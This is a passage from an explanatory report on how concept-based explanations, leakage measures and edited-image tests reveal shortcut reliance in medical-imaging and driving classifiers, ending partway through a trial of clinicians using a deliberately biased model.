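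On photographs of skin, VCR ranked "tattoo" and "purpura/petechiae" (small bleeds under the skin) among the concepts that raised the probability of cancer. The images that best matched these concepts showed blue and purple ink, the same cue that misled Winkler and colleagues' melanoma classifier. Adding purple dots to pictures of skin confirmed that the model relied on this cue. The dots always had an effect on darker skin, but on lighter skin only when the prompt contained no worked examples. A hospital that changes its prompt may therefore change which shortcuts the model uses.

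VCR also found that backgrounds showing a face or scalp lowered the predicted probability of cancer, and tests with edited pictures again gave the same result. These pictures contained no lesions, so they don't show how much a model would underrate a real melanoma on the scalp. On chest X-rays, "wiring" was a leading concept for telling normal from abnormal, and it matched pacemaker wires and heart monitor leads. Janizek and colleagues call this an obvious shortcut, but they don't report testing it by removing the wires, so it remains a well-founded suspicion.

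The method takes only 60 to 90 seconds for a single layer on one graphics processor. But it needs access to the model's internal gradients, so a hospital can't use it on a commercial model that just returns answers.

### Making the network answer through named concepts

A concept bottleneck model is built to use named concepts, so no one has to search for them afterwards. Its first part, g, turns the image into one score per concept, and its second part, f, calculates the answer from those scores. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues built one that grades arthritis on knee X-rays (*Concept Bottleneck Models*, 2020). They used 36,369 data points and ten concepts that radiologists had scored, including joint space narrowing and bone spurs.

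They trained the two parts in three ways. Independent training teaches f from the radiologists' true concept values. Sequential training finishes g first and then teaches f from g's predicted scores. Joint training adjusts both parts at once to minimise

error in the grade + λ × (error in the concepts)

where λ sets how much the concepts matter. On a scale from 0 to 3, the typical error was 0.435 with independent training and 0.418 with the other two, compared with 0.441 for an ordinary network. So naming the concepts cost no accuracy on knees. It did cost some on a test with 200 bird species, where the bottleneck models got 20% to 24% of the photographs wrong and an ordinary network 17.5%.

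A radiologist can correct the model's concept scores. If the model has mistaken an image flaw for a bone spur, she can set the bone spur score to zero, and f recalculates the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing the model's scores with the recorded true values. Correcting two concepts reduced the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. No clinician took part, so the result shows how much correct scores could help but doesn't show how well a busy radiologist would make the corrections. In a jointly trained model with λ set too low, the same replacement slightly increased the error.

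Correcting the model's internal "bone spur" score shows how the grade depends on that score, but not whether the score depends on bone spurs in the X-ray.

Koh and colleagues also tested whether the design reduces reliance on backgrounds. They pasted each bird species onto its own kind of background for training, then reassigned the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network got 62.7% of the photographs wrong, and the jointly trained bottleneck model got 48.2% wrong. Several species share each concept, so a concept such as "black wing" appeared on many backgrounds and was harder to confuse with any one of them. A concept such as "collapsed lung" would offer less protection if 80% of its examples also showed a drain, as in the NIH images.

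### Features that nobody named in advance

Some researchers start from what the network has learned and name it afterwards. In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues traced a car detector inside a network trained on ordinary photographs. The detector combined units from the previous layer that responded to windows, wheels and car bodies. Windows raised its output in the upper part of its field of view and wheels in the lower part, matching their usual positions on a car.

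This mechanism is easy to understand, but in the next layer the network spread the information about cars over units that mostly responded to dogs. A single unit can therefore represent several unrelated things.

Sparse autoencoders try to separate such mixtures. They rewrite a layer's internal numbers, a, as a sum of directions chosen from a large dictionary:

a = s₁d₁ + s₂d₂ + … + remainder

Each d is a learned direction, or feature, and each s is its strength in the current image. Training makes the remainder small while penalising the total strength of the features, which pushes most strengths to zero. A layer with 1,000 numbers might yield a dictionary of 20,000 features, with only 30 active in any one image. A person then names a feature by looking at the images that activate it most strongly.

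Researchers have mostly used this method on language models. In *An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features*, Abdulaal, Fry and colleagues (2024) applied it to a chest X-ray network. A language model wrote a description of each feature based on radiologists' reports, and the software combined the descriptions of the active features into a report for a new X-ray. This makes internal features readable, but the descriptions depend on what the reports mention. A feature that responds to chest drains could be described as "collapsed lung", because those patients' reports would mention collapsed lungs.

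### When the name is wrong

All of these methods depend on labels that a person or another model attached to internal numbers, and those labels can be wrong. The feature VCR labeled "purpura" was ink, and the one it labeled "hair" responded more to scalps than to hair. The researchers noticed because they looked at the matching images, but a reviewer who read only the list of labels might have been reassured to see a skin model using purpura.

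A concept bottleneck model can have the same fault even though experts named its concepts. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) made heat maps of the concept scores in bird models. The map for wing pattern covered the whole bird, and the map for leg colour didn't highlight the leg. The heat maps may be at fault, as the researchers acknowledge. But a model could predict leg colour without looking at legs, because every bird of a species has the same recorded leg colour in this dataset, and the model can recognise the species from any part of the bird.

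High accuracy on the concept doesn't exclude this, just as the invented drain model's 89% accuracy didn't show that it recognised collapsed lungs.

### When a score carries more than its name

Even a correctly named score can contain extra information, a problem called leakage. Suppose a network scores an X-ray 0.90 for "lung edge visible" when there is no drain and 0.99 when there is one. Both scores mean that the edge is visible, and a radiologist would agree with both. But the second part of the model can use the difference between them to detect the drain.

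In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues showed that concept scores can carry information beyond the concepts they are named for. They removed all the fours and fives from a set of handwritten digit images. They then trained one network to score each remaining image for "is a four" and "is a five", and a second network to decide from those two scores whether the digit was odd or even. Both concepts were false for every image, so their true values contained no information about whether the digit was odd or even. Accuracy should therefore have been 50%, but it was 69%.

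This happened even though the first network was not trained on the odd or even labels. A concept score reflects how far an image lies from the boundary between "four" and "not a four". Different digits lie at different distances from that boundary, and the second network learned to use those differences.

Margeloiu and colleagues found leakage on knee X-rays by giving each model a single concept. They compared the typical errors with those of a predictor that received the true concept value and never saw the image:

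| Model | Error with one concept | Error with all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential training | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent training | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| True concept values only | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

With joint training, the model was almost as accurate with one concept as with ten. A single fact about a knee can't account for that accuracy, so the concept's score must have carried other information about the grade. A radiologist who read "bone spurs: severe" next to the answer would see a plausible but incomplete explanation of how the model reached it.

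Missing concepts make the problem worse. In another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, the right answer depended on three independent concepts, but the network had scores for only two of them. Predicting the answer from the true values of those two concepts gave an AUROC of 0.875. The jointly trained network reached 0.999 because the scores named for those two concepts also carried information about the third, which could be partly predicted from each score.

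### When parts interact

A person can correctly identify each part of a model and still misjudge what the parts do together. The car detector that Olah and colleagues describe responds to windows above wheels. An overturned car has its wheels above its windows, so the detector might miss it, even though an automated vehicle would still need to avoid it. Testing the window unit and the wheel unit separately would not reveal this problem.

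*On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019) gives an extreme case in which a model answers "yes" when an image contains an odd number of several concepts. Each concept appears in half of the images, independently of the others. Knowing whether each concept but one is present therefore predicts the answer no better than a coin toss. TCAV could miss all of the concepts, because none of them consistently raises or lowers the model's score.

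ConceptSHAP divides the credit among concepts by averaging what each one adds over every order in which a tester could add them. With two concepts in the odd-number model, the first one added contributes nothing and the second makes the answer fully predictable, so each gets half the credit. That split is fair, but a reviewer can't tell from it that neither concept works without the other.

### What lies outside the parts

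A reviewer may approve every concept on a list without knowing how much of the decision the list covers. Yeh and colleagues measure this with a completeness score:

completeness = (accuracy from the concepts − chance) / (accuracy of the whole model − chance)

The accuracy from the concepts is measured by training a small network to rebuild the model's internal numbers from the concept scores alone. The model's later layers, which are kept unchanged, then produce an answer from the rebuilt numbers.

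Suppose a model for collapsed lungs is right on 90% of images, guessing would be right on 50%, and predictions from the approved concepts alone are right on 80%. The completeness is (0.80 − 0.50) / (0.90 − 0.50) = 0.75. The approved concepts leave a quarter of the model's above-chance accuracy unexplained, and all of that quarter could come from chest drains. Yeh and colleagues note that a tester could have ten concepts with high TCAV scores and still be unable to explain the predictions.

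Even a completeness of 1 would show only that the concept scores contain enough information to match the model's accuracy. Because the scores are continuous, some of that information may not be about the concepts themselves. The model could also reach the same accuracy in a different way and be right on different patients.

*Knee-xRAI* (2026) more directly examines a mixed design, an arthritis grader whose input includes 50 numbers describing the joint space, bone spurs and hardening of the bone. The researchers either set these numbers to zero or shuffled them on 1,656 test images. The table shows agreement with the correct grade, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Agreement was 0.844 with the numbers unchanged.

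| Features changed | Set to zero | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| All 50 | 0.745 | 0.559 |
| Joint space (22) | 0.741 | 0.585 |
| Bone spurs (10) | 0.839 | 0.836 |
| Bone hardening (18) | 0.835 | 0.834 |

The grader kept most of its agreement when every named feature was set to zero, so much of its information must come from outside those features. But shuffling them reduced agreement far more, which means the grader still uses them and misleading measurements are evidently worse for it than missing ones. Because the two columns give different estimates of how much the grader relies on its named features, a manufacturer quoting one figure should explain which change produced it. The bone spur measurements hardly matter in either column, which a radiologist might not expect given that they are among the inputs.

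### How far the repairs go

One response is to measure leakage. The mutual information between two quantities is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. A concept score leaks if it has more mutual information with the diagnosis than the true concept label does. In the digit experiment, the scores had some mutual information with the target even though the true labels had none. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) defines one measure for this leakage and another for the information a score carries about other concepts.

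These quantities are hard to calculate for real networks. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) tested its measure mainly on synthetic data and found that the measure's stability depended on which classifier was used to estimate it. A high value is a useful warning, but a low one may only mean that the estimator failed to detect leakage. The measures also detect information in a score whether or not the rest of the model uses it.

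Another repair is to turn each score into a yes or no before passing it to the second part of the model. The scores of 0.90 and 0.99 for the lung edge would both become "yes", and the drain information would disappear. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested such hard concepts on data where the concepts were uninformative by design. Accuracy fell to about 50%, as it should. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes this approach as an ad hoc restriction. It also doesn't always work. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together reveal a lot about an image. And if the "lung edge" score itself responds to drains, rounding it to "yes" doesn't correct the mistake.

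Strict bottlenecks also lose accuracy when the list of concepts is incomplete. In *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) trained bird models with only 22 concepts. A strict model reached 47.6% accuracy, while one with 500 additional unnamed numbers reached 73.3%. The second model predicted the concepts about as well and still improved when he corrected its concept predictions. He argues that leakage is benign if a model keeps each concept in a known place, where a person can change it, and stores everything else separately. To encourage this, he trains the model to answer correctly when all the concepts are set to their true values.

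He also compared how the two models weighted the concepts. For each species, he listed the five most heavily weighted inputs in each model. On average, the two lists shared 4.3 inputs, almost as many as the lists from two separately trained strict models. So the model with unnamed numbers seems to use its named concepts in much the same way as the strict model does.

This is a convincing case against banning leakage in general, but it doesn't show whether a model relies on the right features. The additional 26 percentage points came from numbers that nobody had named, and in a medical model those could represent drains or a hospital's scanner. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that concerns about shortcuts are legitimate but sets them aside because they apply to all neural networks. That is true, but it doesn't reduce the risk for a hospital using such a model.

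Still, keeping the remainder separate lets a tester change it without changing the named scores. Suppose a model with this design gives a patient with a chest drain a 95% probability of a collapsed lung. The tester keeps that patient's named scores but swaps in the remainder from a patient without a drain, and the probability falls to 40%. That 55-point drop came from something outside the named concepts. It may not be the drain, because the two patients differ in many ways. To test the drain alone, the tester would need a copy of the first X-ray with only the drain removed. If swapping the remainder had left the probability unchanged for this pair and many others, the named scores would account for the model's answers, and the tester could focus on whether those scores measure the concepts they are named after.

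## What can be learned by changing the image and watching the output?

A tester can directly measure how much a model relies on a chest drain by scoring an X-ray and a copy that lacks only the drain, then subtracting one score from the other. This doesn't require estimating reliance from inside the network, so it works even on a commercial product that returns only a score. Unlike a heat map, it also measures how much the drain changes the output. For example, removing the drain might lower the model's predicted probability of a collapsed lung by 40 percentage points.

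Making the copy is the hard part. If the editing software removes the drain but also smooths the lung behind it, the 40 points are the combined effect of both changes, and the subtraction doesn't show how much each contributed.

### Covering and revealing regions

The simplest edit is to paint over part of the image. A tester can also do the reverse and cover everything except one part. The two tests can disagree, as an invented model shows. It gives a 90% probability of a collapsed lung whenever it sees a drain or a hospital's metal token, and 10% when it sees neither:

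| What the tester covers | Probability |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 90% |
| The drain | 90% |
| The token | 90% |
| The drain and the token | 10% |
| Everything except the drain | 90% |

Covering one region at a time would miss both shortcuts, because the model can still use one when the other is covered. Real images have this redundancy too. In the NIH X-rays that Zech and colleagues studied, about 36 of 49 regions were each enough to identify the hospital, so covering any one of them would leave the hospital just as recognisable. Covering every pair of the 49 regions would take 1,176 edits per image.

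The cover can also affect the output. A black rectangle over a lung resembles nothing in the training images, and a network may respond to the rectangle rather than to the loss of the tissue beneath it. Testers can repeat the edit with a grey patch, a blur, and a patch from another X-ray. If the score drops only with the black rectangle, the rectangle itself is probably responsible. The cover's outline can also give information away, because a cover cut to the exact shape of a drain preserves the drain's long, thin shape in the image.

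### Pasting and removing objects

Pasting an object into an image tests whether that object is enough to change the output. In the COVID-19 study, the researchers did this by swapping side markers. They also swapped random patches as a control, which was just as important because it showed how much any pasted patch changes the score.

Removing an object is harder because something has to fill the gap. The camera did not record the street behind a parked car, so the software has to generate it, and the generated street may contain another cue that could affect the model's output.

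*Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving*, a 2021 survey, describes a method for finding the object responsible for a driving decision. If removing a pedestrian changes the model's decision from "Stop" to "Go", the model was stopping for the pedestrian. If the decision stays at "Stop", the pedestrian may not have mattered, or the model may have had a second reason to stop, such as a red light. To tell which, the tester would have to remove the pedestrian from a scene with no other reason to stop.

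### Adding a disease to a chest X-ray

An image generator can produce a convincing pneumonia, which cutting and pasting can't do because the disease changes the texture of the lung without a clear edge. Cooke and colleagues built a generator called RoentMod. It takes a real X-ray and a short prompt, such as "right pleural effusion" (fluid around the right lung), and makes a counterfactual image, meaning a copy altered in one chosen respect.

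RoentMod uses RoentGen, an image generator that other researchers had trained on X-rays and reports from a hospital in Boston. Generators of this type learn to turn noise into an image that matches a text prompt. RoentMod starts from the patient's X-ray instead of pure noise. It adds enough noise to hide some of the detail, then removes the noise, guided by the prompt. A radiologist chose the amount of noise and the strength of the prompt's influence after comparing 100 combinations of the two settings on five normal X-rays. An edit takes less than two seconds on a consumer graphics card.

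To check the edits, Cooke and colleagues took 100 normal X-rays and added eight findings to each, one per edited image. Two readers each judged 400 of the 800 edited images without seeing the prompts. They accepted 745 (93%) as realistic. For six of the findings, they saw the requested finding in 89% (pneumonia) to 99% (hernia and lung mass) of the images. They saw emphysema in only 76% and lung nodules in 70%, so the researchers dropped both from the later tests.

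The 93% is hard to interpret because the readers saw no real X-rays for comparison. A more serious problem is that the edits often added an enlarged heart that nobody had asked for. It appeared in 92% of the images with added oedema (fluid in the lungs), which makes medical sense because heart failure causes both. But it also appeared in 35% to 50% of the images for each of the other findings.

The researchers then gave four existing models pairs of images, each a normal X-ray and an edited copy. They converted every score to a percentile, its rank among that model's scores for the whole collection. If a model assesses each disease separately, adding a lung mass should raise the mass score and leave the others roughly unchanged.

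Every model failed this test to some degree. ElixrB's scores for pneumonia and oedema rose by 58 to 75 percentile points when the edit had added something else. Ark+ was the least affected, but adding a mass still raised its other scores by 20 to 58 points. Two smaller models had the same design, and the one trained only on the NIH collection showed less of this problem than the one trained on four collections. More varied training data evidently didn't prevent it.

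Some of these increases may be correct. If an edit meant to add pneumonia also enlarges the heart, the model should give a higher score for an enlarged heart. A higher hernia score after adding oedema is harder to justify. However, the comparison is always between a real X-ray and a generated copy, so a model that reacted to invisible traces of the generator could raise all its scores at once, and the result would look much like a shortcut. Percentiles can also make small changes look large. If many normal X-rays have almost the same low score, a tiny increase moves an image past thousands of others.

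### What retraining achieved

Cooke and colleagues also used RoentMod to train a new model, combining 65,315 real NIH X-rays with 136,000 generated ones. The generated images showed diseases one at a time, so that the model would see them without their usual companions. The table compares its AUROC with that of the existing model trained only on NIH images, which comes first in each pair:

| Finding | NIH | PadChest (Spain) | CheXpert (California) |
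|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.93 → 0.96 | 0.89 → 0.91 | 0.74 → 0.81 |
| Oedema | 0.77 → 0.96 | 0.78 → 0.81 | 0.72 → 0.77 |
| Fluid around the lung | 0.89 → 0.94 | 0.84 → 0.85 | 0.83 → 0.86 |
| Pneumonia | 0.74 → 0.80 | 0.67 → 0.69 | 0.54 → 0.57 |
| Hernia | 0.88 → 0.99 | 0.80 → 0.91 | no result |
| Lung mass | 0.83 → 0.89 | 0.86 → 0.85 | 0.58 → 0.59 |

The gains on outside data are mostly small but consistent. They don't prove that the new model improved because it stopped using shortcuts, since it also learned from many more images, made by a generator trained on data from another hospital. Ark+ still did better on the Spanish images for every finding except hernia.

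When the researchers repeated the editing test, most of the unwanted increases had disappeared. However, the same generator produced both the training images and the test images, which weakens this evidence. The new model had also learned to lower its scores for other diseases once it detected one, because each edit added only one disease. Patients often have several diseases, so a hospital would need to test for this fault before using such a model.

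### Letting software search for the change

RoentMod can test only the findings that someone asks it to add. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues instead trained generators to find out which changes to an image would alter a classifier's answer, in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (published in 2023 as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers*). They examined five classifiers that distinguish melanomas from harmless lookalikes, including two smartphone apps, Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection.

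Training rewarded each generator for producing altered photographs that a second network rated as real, that the classifier gave a chosen score, and that the generator could turn back into roughly the original. The last requirement discourages unnecessary changes.

An earlier version of this method measured realism by comparing each altered photograph with real ones that had similar classifier scores. If harmless moles often appear next to hair, a generator trained this way might add hair to its "benign" images even though hair doesn't affect the classifier's score. DeGrave and colleagues compared the altered photographs with real ones of every score, so training rewarded adding hair only if it changed the classifier's score.

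For each photograph and classifier, the software produced one version that the classifier called benign and another that it called malignant. Two dermatologists then described the differences without knowing which version was which or which classifier was involved. They first wrote descriptions in their own words, which the researchers grouped into a list to speed up the rest. The analysis used 100 photographs taken through a dermatoscope (a magnifying instrument) and 92 taken with ordinary cameras, which made 960 pairs across five classifiers. Each dermatologist took about half an hour per 20 pairs, or roughly 24 hours in total.

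Dermatologists also use many of the differences. Darker pigment in the lesion was the most common difference for every classifier, and it nearly always shifted the output toward malignant. The exception was ModelDerm on dermatoscope images, a type absent from its training data. Other differences lay outside the lesion, including hair, brown spots, skin texture and a pink tint across the whole image. Scanoma wrongly flagged one harmless lesion partly because the surrounding skin lacked prominent grooves.

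The pairs usually differed in several ways at once, so they can't show how much each difference contributed. To test colour separately, the researchers shifted the tint of all 20,260 dermatoscope images by a fixed calculation, without changing any shapes. DeepDerm rated pinker images as more benign and Scanoma rated them as more malignant, as in the generated pairs. The largest change was a drop of 0.17 in DeepDerm's score, on a scale from 0 to 1. A different lamp or camera setting could have a similar effect in a clinic.

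This combination makes the audit more convincing than the RoentMod test. The researchers used generated images to find a candidate feature without having to guess it in advance, then confirmed it with a simple edit to thousands of real photographs. They could confirm only colour this way, because they had no reliable way to alter hair or pigment patterns alone. They also couldn't tell whether darker background skin in the generated images represented skin tone or lighting. And dermatologists can report only differences they notice and can describe.

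### Trying to prove an explanation wrong

A tissue slide is much larger than the patch a model examines at one time, so pathologists can make some comparisons without generating new images. Schirris and colleagues tested their explanation of the bowel-cancer model this way. They moved the patch slightly to bring in a new kind of tissue while keeping most of the view the same. In one place, the score rose from 6 to 11 as fat cells mixed with the tumour came into view.

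The tests were meant to find counterexamples. To be a general rule, "immune cells lower the score" must hold for every patch, so the cases where the score rose were enough to refute it. But an explanation that passes ten tests could still fail the eleventh, especially if the person choosing the patches wants it to succeed.

The researchers also measured how well an explanation predicts the model's scores. They asked GPT-4o, a vision-language model, to describe 132 patches in words. It then had to predict from each description and an explanation whether the risk score was high or low. The table gives the AUROC of these predictions:

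| Explanation supplied | All 132 patches | The 29 with the most extreme scores |
|---|---|---|
| Camels raise the score, cows lower it | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Immune cells raise it, tumour cells lower it | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| Tumour cells raise it, immune cells lower it | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Detailed explanation from earlier analyses | 0.62 | 0.79 |

The nonsense explanation predicted the scores about as well as guessing, and the reversed one did worse, which suggests that GPT-4o followed its instructions. But the detailed explanation, which covered tumour structure and invasion into fat, did no better than a single line about tumour and immune cells. Either the details add little, or GPT-4o's descriptions were too crude to show their value. Even a good result in this test wouldn't establish that the model relies on the named feature, because an explanation can predict a score by naming something that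 merely accompanies the real cause. Moving the window gives stronger evidence of reliance.

### Changing a street scene

A driving decision can depend on many objects, so a generated change to the whole scene may be impossible to interpret. Jacob, Zablocki and colleagues, in *STEEX*, dealt with this by letting the user choose what may change. Their software first labels every pixel as one of 20 categories, such as road, car or building. A generator can redraw the scene from this label map, S, and a list of numbers, z, that describes how each category looks. The software then searches for the z that minimises

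(penalty if the model does not switch to the opposite decision) + λ × (distance between z and the original z)

where λ sets how strongly the search favours small changes. If the user selects "traffic light", the search can alter only the numbers for traffic lights.

The researchers applied this method to a classifier that looks at one frame and decides whether the car can move forward. In one scene, changing the traffic light to green switched the decision to "move forward", even though a stopped car still blocked the way. When they selected "building" as the region to change, adding green or red gleams to the walls also changed the decision.

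STEEX keeps every object in place, so it can't test whether distance affects the model's output. *OCTET* (Zemni, Chen and colleagues, 2023) removes this restriction. Its generator represents a scene as up to 40 ellipses, each with a position, size, shape, angle and appearance. The search can therefore move a car closer, repaint it or add another one. In one scene, the model did not output "Stop" although the car ahead appeared to be braking. The output changed to "Stop" when that car was closer and its brake lights were clearer. It also changed to "Stop" when another car's brake lights came on, which the researchers hadn't expected.

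One study tested whether edited images help people understand a model. It used a classifier deliberately trained with a fault, so that cars on the left affected its prediction of whether the vehicle could turn right. Thirteen of the 20 people who saw examples with edited copies mentioned the left side when they described the model, compared with none of the 20 who saw only the originals.

Both methods explain classifiers that label single frames, but a detector or an end-to-end driving model is harder to test. *ContextShift*, which altered the surroundings of objects in photographs, shows one way to test a detector. The tester replaces the background around a person, leaves the person's pixels unchanged, and checks whether the detector still returns a box around the person. Unlike a heat map, this test works even when the detector misses the person, because a missing box counts as a result.

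### Paired scenes in a simulator

A simulator avoids the problem of inventing what lies behind an object, because it already has a complete description of the scene. Suppose an engineer wants to know whether a pedestrian detector relies on pavement. The test could run like this:

1. Save the scene, including every position, the weather, the light and the random numbers that control other traffic.
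2. Replay it without any change and compare the detector's outputs. Any difference is noise in the simulator or the software.
3. Replace the pavement under the pedestrian with grass, leaving everything else as it was.
4. Replay the scene along the same path and record when the detector first reports the pedestrian.

In a hypothetical example, a detector reports a person on pavement from 38 metres away but the same person on grass from only 22 metres. At 50 kilometres per hour, the 16-metre difference means about 1.2 seconds less warning.

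This comparison works only if the car follows a fixed path. If the detector controls the brakes, the car slows earlier in one run, and every later frame differs in more than the ground. Letting the car react is still useful as a separate test because it shows whether the delay leads to a collision.

A simulator lets an engineer remove a pedestrian from a scene while giving an end-to-end driving model the same speed history, which is impossible with a recorded drive.

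These tests are limited because the camera images are computer graphics. A detector may rely on fabric texture or lens glare that the simulator doesn't reproduce, or it may treat simulated grass as something other than grass. Engineers can repeat a few of the pairs on a test track with a dummy. If the differences are similar to those in the simulator, the simulated results deserve more weight.

### Was it the feature or the edit?

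The main objection to all these tests is that an edit may change more than the tester intended, or produce an image unlike any real one. A change in the output is then weak evidence of how the model behaves in a clinic or on a road.

The most common check is to have experts look at the edited images. They can spot a missing rib or an enlarged heart that wasn't requested, but not changes too faint to see, which networks can respond to. An edited image can also look realistic and still be biologically wrong. *When expertise fails*, a study of generated images of the skin disease vitiligo, points out that the field lacks standard benchmarks for whether generated medical images are biologically valid as well as convincing.

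Generated images may not represent real cases well. In *Finetuning of GLIDE stable diffusion model for AI-based text-conditional image synthesis*, a dermatologist identified the right type of lesion in 89% of generated images but only 40% of real ones, seemingly because the generator produced textbook cases. The dermatologist could also tell generated images from real ones with 96% accuracy. These images came from text alone, so edits of real photographs may turn out better. But an editing model that adds only textbook pneumonia would reveal little about how a diagnostic model handles faint cases.

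Editing software can alter an X-ray in ways that nobody can see, and a sham edit controls for this. The tester runs the X-ray through the same software without changing anything of interest, then compares the real edit with the sham instead of with the original. Suppose a model gives a 70% probability of a collapsed lung for the original X-ray, 62% after a sham edit, and 30% after the software removes a chest drain. Removing the drain then lowered the probability by about 32 points, and the software alone accounts for the other 8.

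The studies meet this standard to different degrees. OCTET's first step redraws the original scene and is designed to preserve the features that matter to the model's decision, so it comes close to a sham edit. The skin audit compares two generated images, which cancels any trace that appears in both. RoentMod's test of existing models has no such control, although the software could easily provide one with a prompt for a normal X-ray. STEEX allows small errors outside the selected region, so a slight change in a building's colour could contribute to a result that the user attributes to the traffic light.

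Using several generators helps guard against mistaking one generator's quirks for a real result. DeGrave and colleagues retrained some of theirs from scratch and found that the same attributes still varied. But generators with the same design and training photographs can share a fault, so agreement between different designs would be more persuasive. For chest X-rays, Cooke and colleagues mention RadEdit, which uses a person's outline to restrict the edit to one area. If RoentMod and RadEdit produced the same increase in a hernia score, the increase would be less likely to come from the generator.

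Naturally occurring pairs contain no generated images. Cooke and colleagues found 3,261 cases in which a patient with a normal X-ray developed one of the tested findings within two years, and used these pairs to judge how well RoentMod's edits preserve anatomy. On one measure, a lower score means the images are more alike. In the hernia group, X-rays of different people scored about 224, RoentMod's edits 183 and real follow-ups 125. For pneumonia, the edits' score (148) was much closer to that of the follow-ups (139), and the edits scored better throughout on a different measure.

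Someone could also run the tested models on these natural pairs. If a model's hernia score rose when patients developed oedema, that would support the result from the edits. It wouldn't be conclusive, because over two years patients also age and change weight, and the scanner may be replaced. Driving offers cleaner pairs, since a camera at a junction can record almost the same scene just before and after the light changes. Natural pairs and edits have different weaknesses, so a result that appears in both is hard to dismiss.

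### How much does a clean result prove?

Suppose a tester removes the drains from 300 X-rays and the model's answer never changes. The true rate of changes could still be above zero. If it is p, the chance that n independent pairs all show no change is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

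| Pairs, none with a change | Upper bound on the rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% |
| 300 | about 1% |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% |
| 30,000 | about 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

If the output changed in exactly 1% of all such pairs, a test of 300 pairs would still show no changes about one time in 20. If one of the 300 pairs shows a change, the upper bound on the rate rises to about 1.6%, and the tester would need about 474 pairs in total, with no further changes, to bring it back to 1%.

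The tester has to decide in advance what counts as a change in the output. Almost any edit moves a network's score slightly, so the tester might count only a shift of more than 5 percentage points or a different diagnosis. The safety case has to establish how low this threshold must be.

The formula also requires independent pairs. At 30 frames per second, 300 consecutive video frames cover only ten seconds of one drive, so they amount to far fewer than 300 independent tests. Repeated X-rays of the same patient are also correlated, though less strongly. Suppose the 300 pairs come from 30 patients, ten from each, and results within a patient have a correlation of 0.5. A standard correction divides 300 by 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, which leaves the equivalent of about 55 independent pairs and a bound of roughly 5.5%.

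Failed edits also weaken the result, because the model's output won't change if the software didn't remove the drain. If edits succeed 89% of the time, as RoentMod's did for pneumonia, only about 267 of the 300 pairs are valid tests, and the bound rises to 1.1%. The result could be much weaker if the software fails mostly on large, obvious drains, which may be the ones the model relies on most.

Checking the edits takes much longer than generating them. At RoentMod's speed, a computer could produce 30,000 images in about 17 hours, but one expert working at the dermatologists' pace of 40 pairs an hour would need 750 hours to check them. Experts will usually check only a sample, so a tester claiming a bound of 1 in 10,000 should also report how many edits were checked and how many of those had failed.

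Even a perfect set of 30,000 pairs supports a claim only about the kinds of images and edits it contains. If every pair came from one hospital and the software removed one type of drain, the bound doesn't cover other hospitals, other drains, pacemaker wires or a metal token. Discarding difficult images narrows the claim further. The skin audit kept only photographs that gave usable pairs for all five classifiers. That was sensible for comparing the classifiers, but a bound calculated from those pairs wouldn't apply to the photographs it left out.

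Testing more features also takes more pairs. With 20 features and 300 clean pairs for each, every bound is about 1%, but the 95% confidence applies to each bound alone. For 95% confidence that all 20 bounds hold together, a simple correction replaces 0.05 with 0.05/20, which changes 3/n to about 6/n. To keep each bound at about 1%, the tester then needs 600 pairs per feature, or 12,000 in all, and a new set of 12,000 for each additional scanner or type of weather that needs its own bounds.

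## Can radiologists and engineers spot a faulty model from its explanations?

People use explanations for case review and for model audits. In case review, a radiologist looks at one patient's X-ray, the model's answer and perhaps a heat map, and decides within seconds or minutes whether to accept the answer. In a model audit, someone studies many cases before the model is released and decides whether anyone should use it. The dermatologists who compared edited skin images were doing part of an audit.

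The invented drain model is right on 890 of 1,000 X-rays. A radiologist reviewing those 890 cases is correct to accept the model's answers, even if every heat map highlights a drain, but an auditor who approves the model after seeing the same cases has made a serious mistake because the model relies on drains.

No one has time to review a case during emergency braking, so explanations of driving models can help only in an audit or after a failure. In most of the experiments, however, doctors reviewed single cases.

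### Doctors with a deliberately biased model

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a randomised trial led by Sarah Jabbour, with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at each patient's chest X-ray, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) were as causes. According to The Hospitalist, each clinician judged two cases alone, then six with a model's predictions, then one with advice from a hypothetical colleague.

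Three of the six predictions came from an ordinary model and three from a biased one. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, a copy of the trial's registration, lists the biases. One version always rated heart failure as likely in patients with a body mass index of 30 or more. Another did the same for pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over, and a third for COPD whenever the researchers had applied a filter to the X-ray. Each clinician saw only one of these versions. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to also get heat maps and 231 to go without them.

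Working alone, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points their accuracy changed with the model, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

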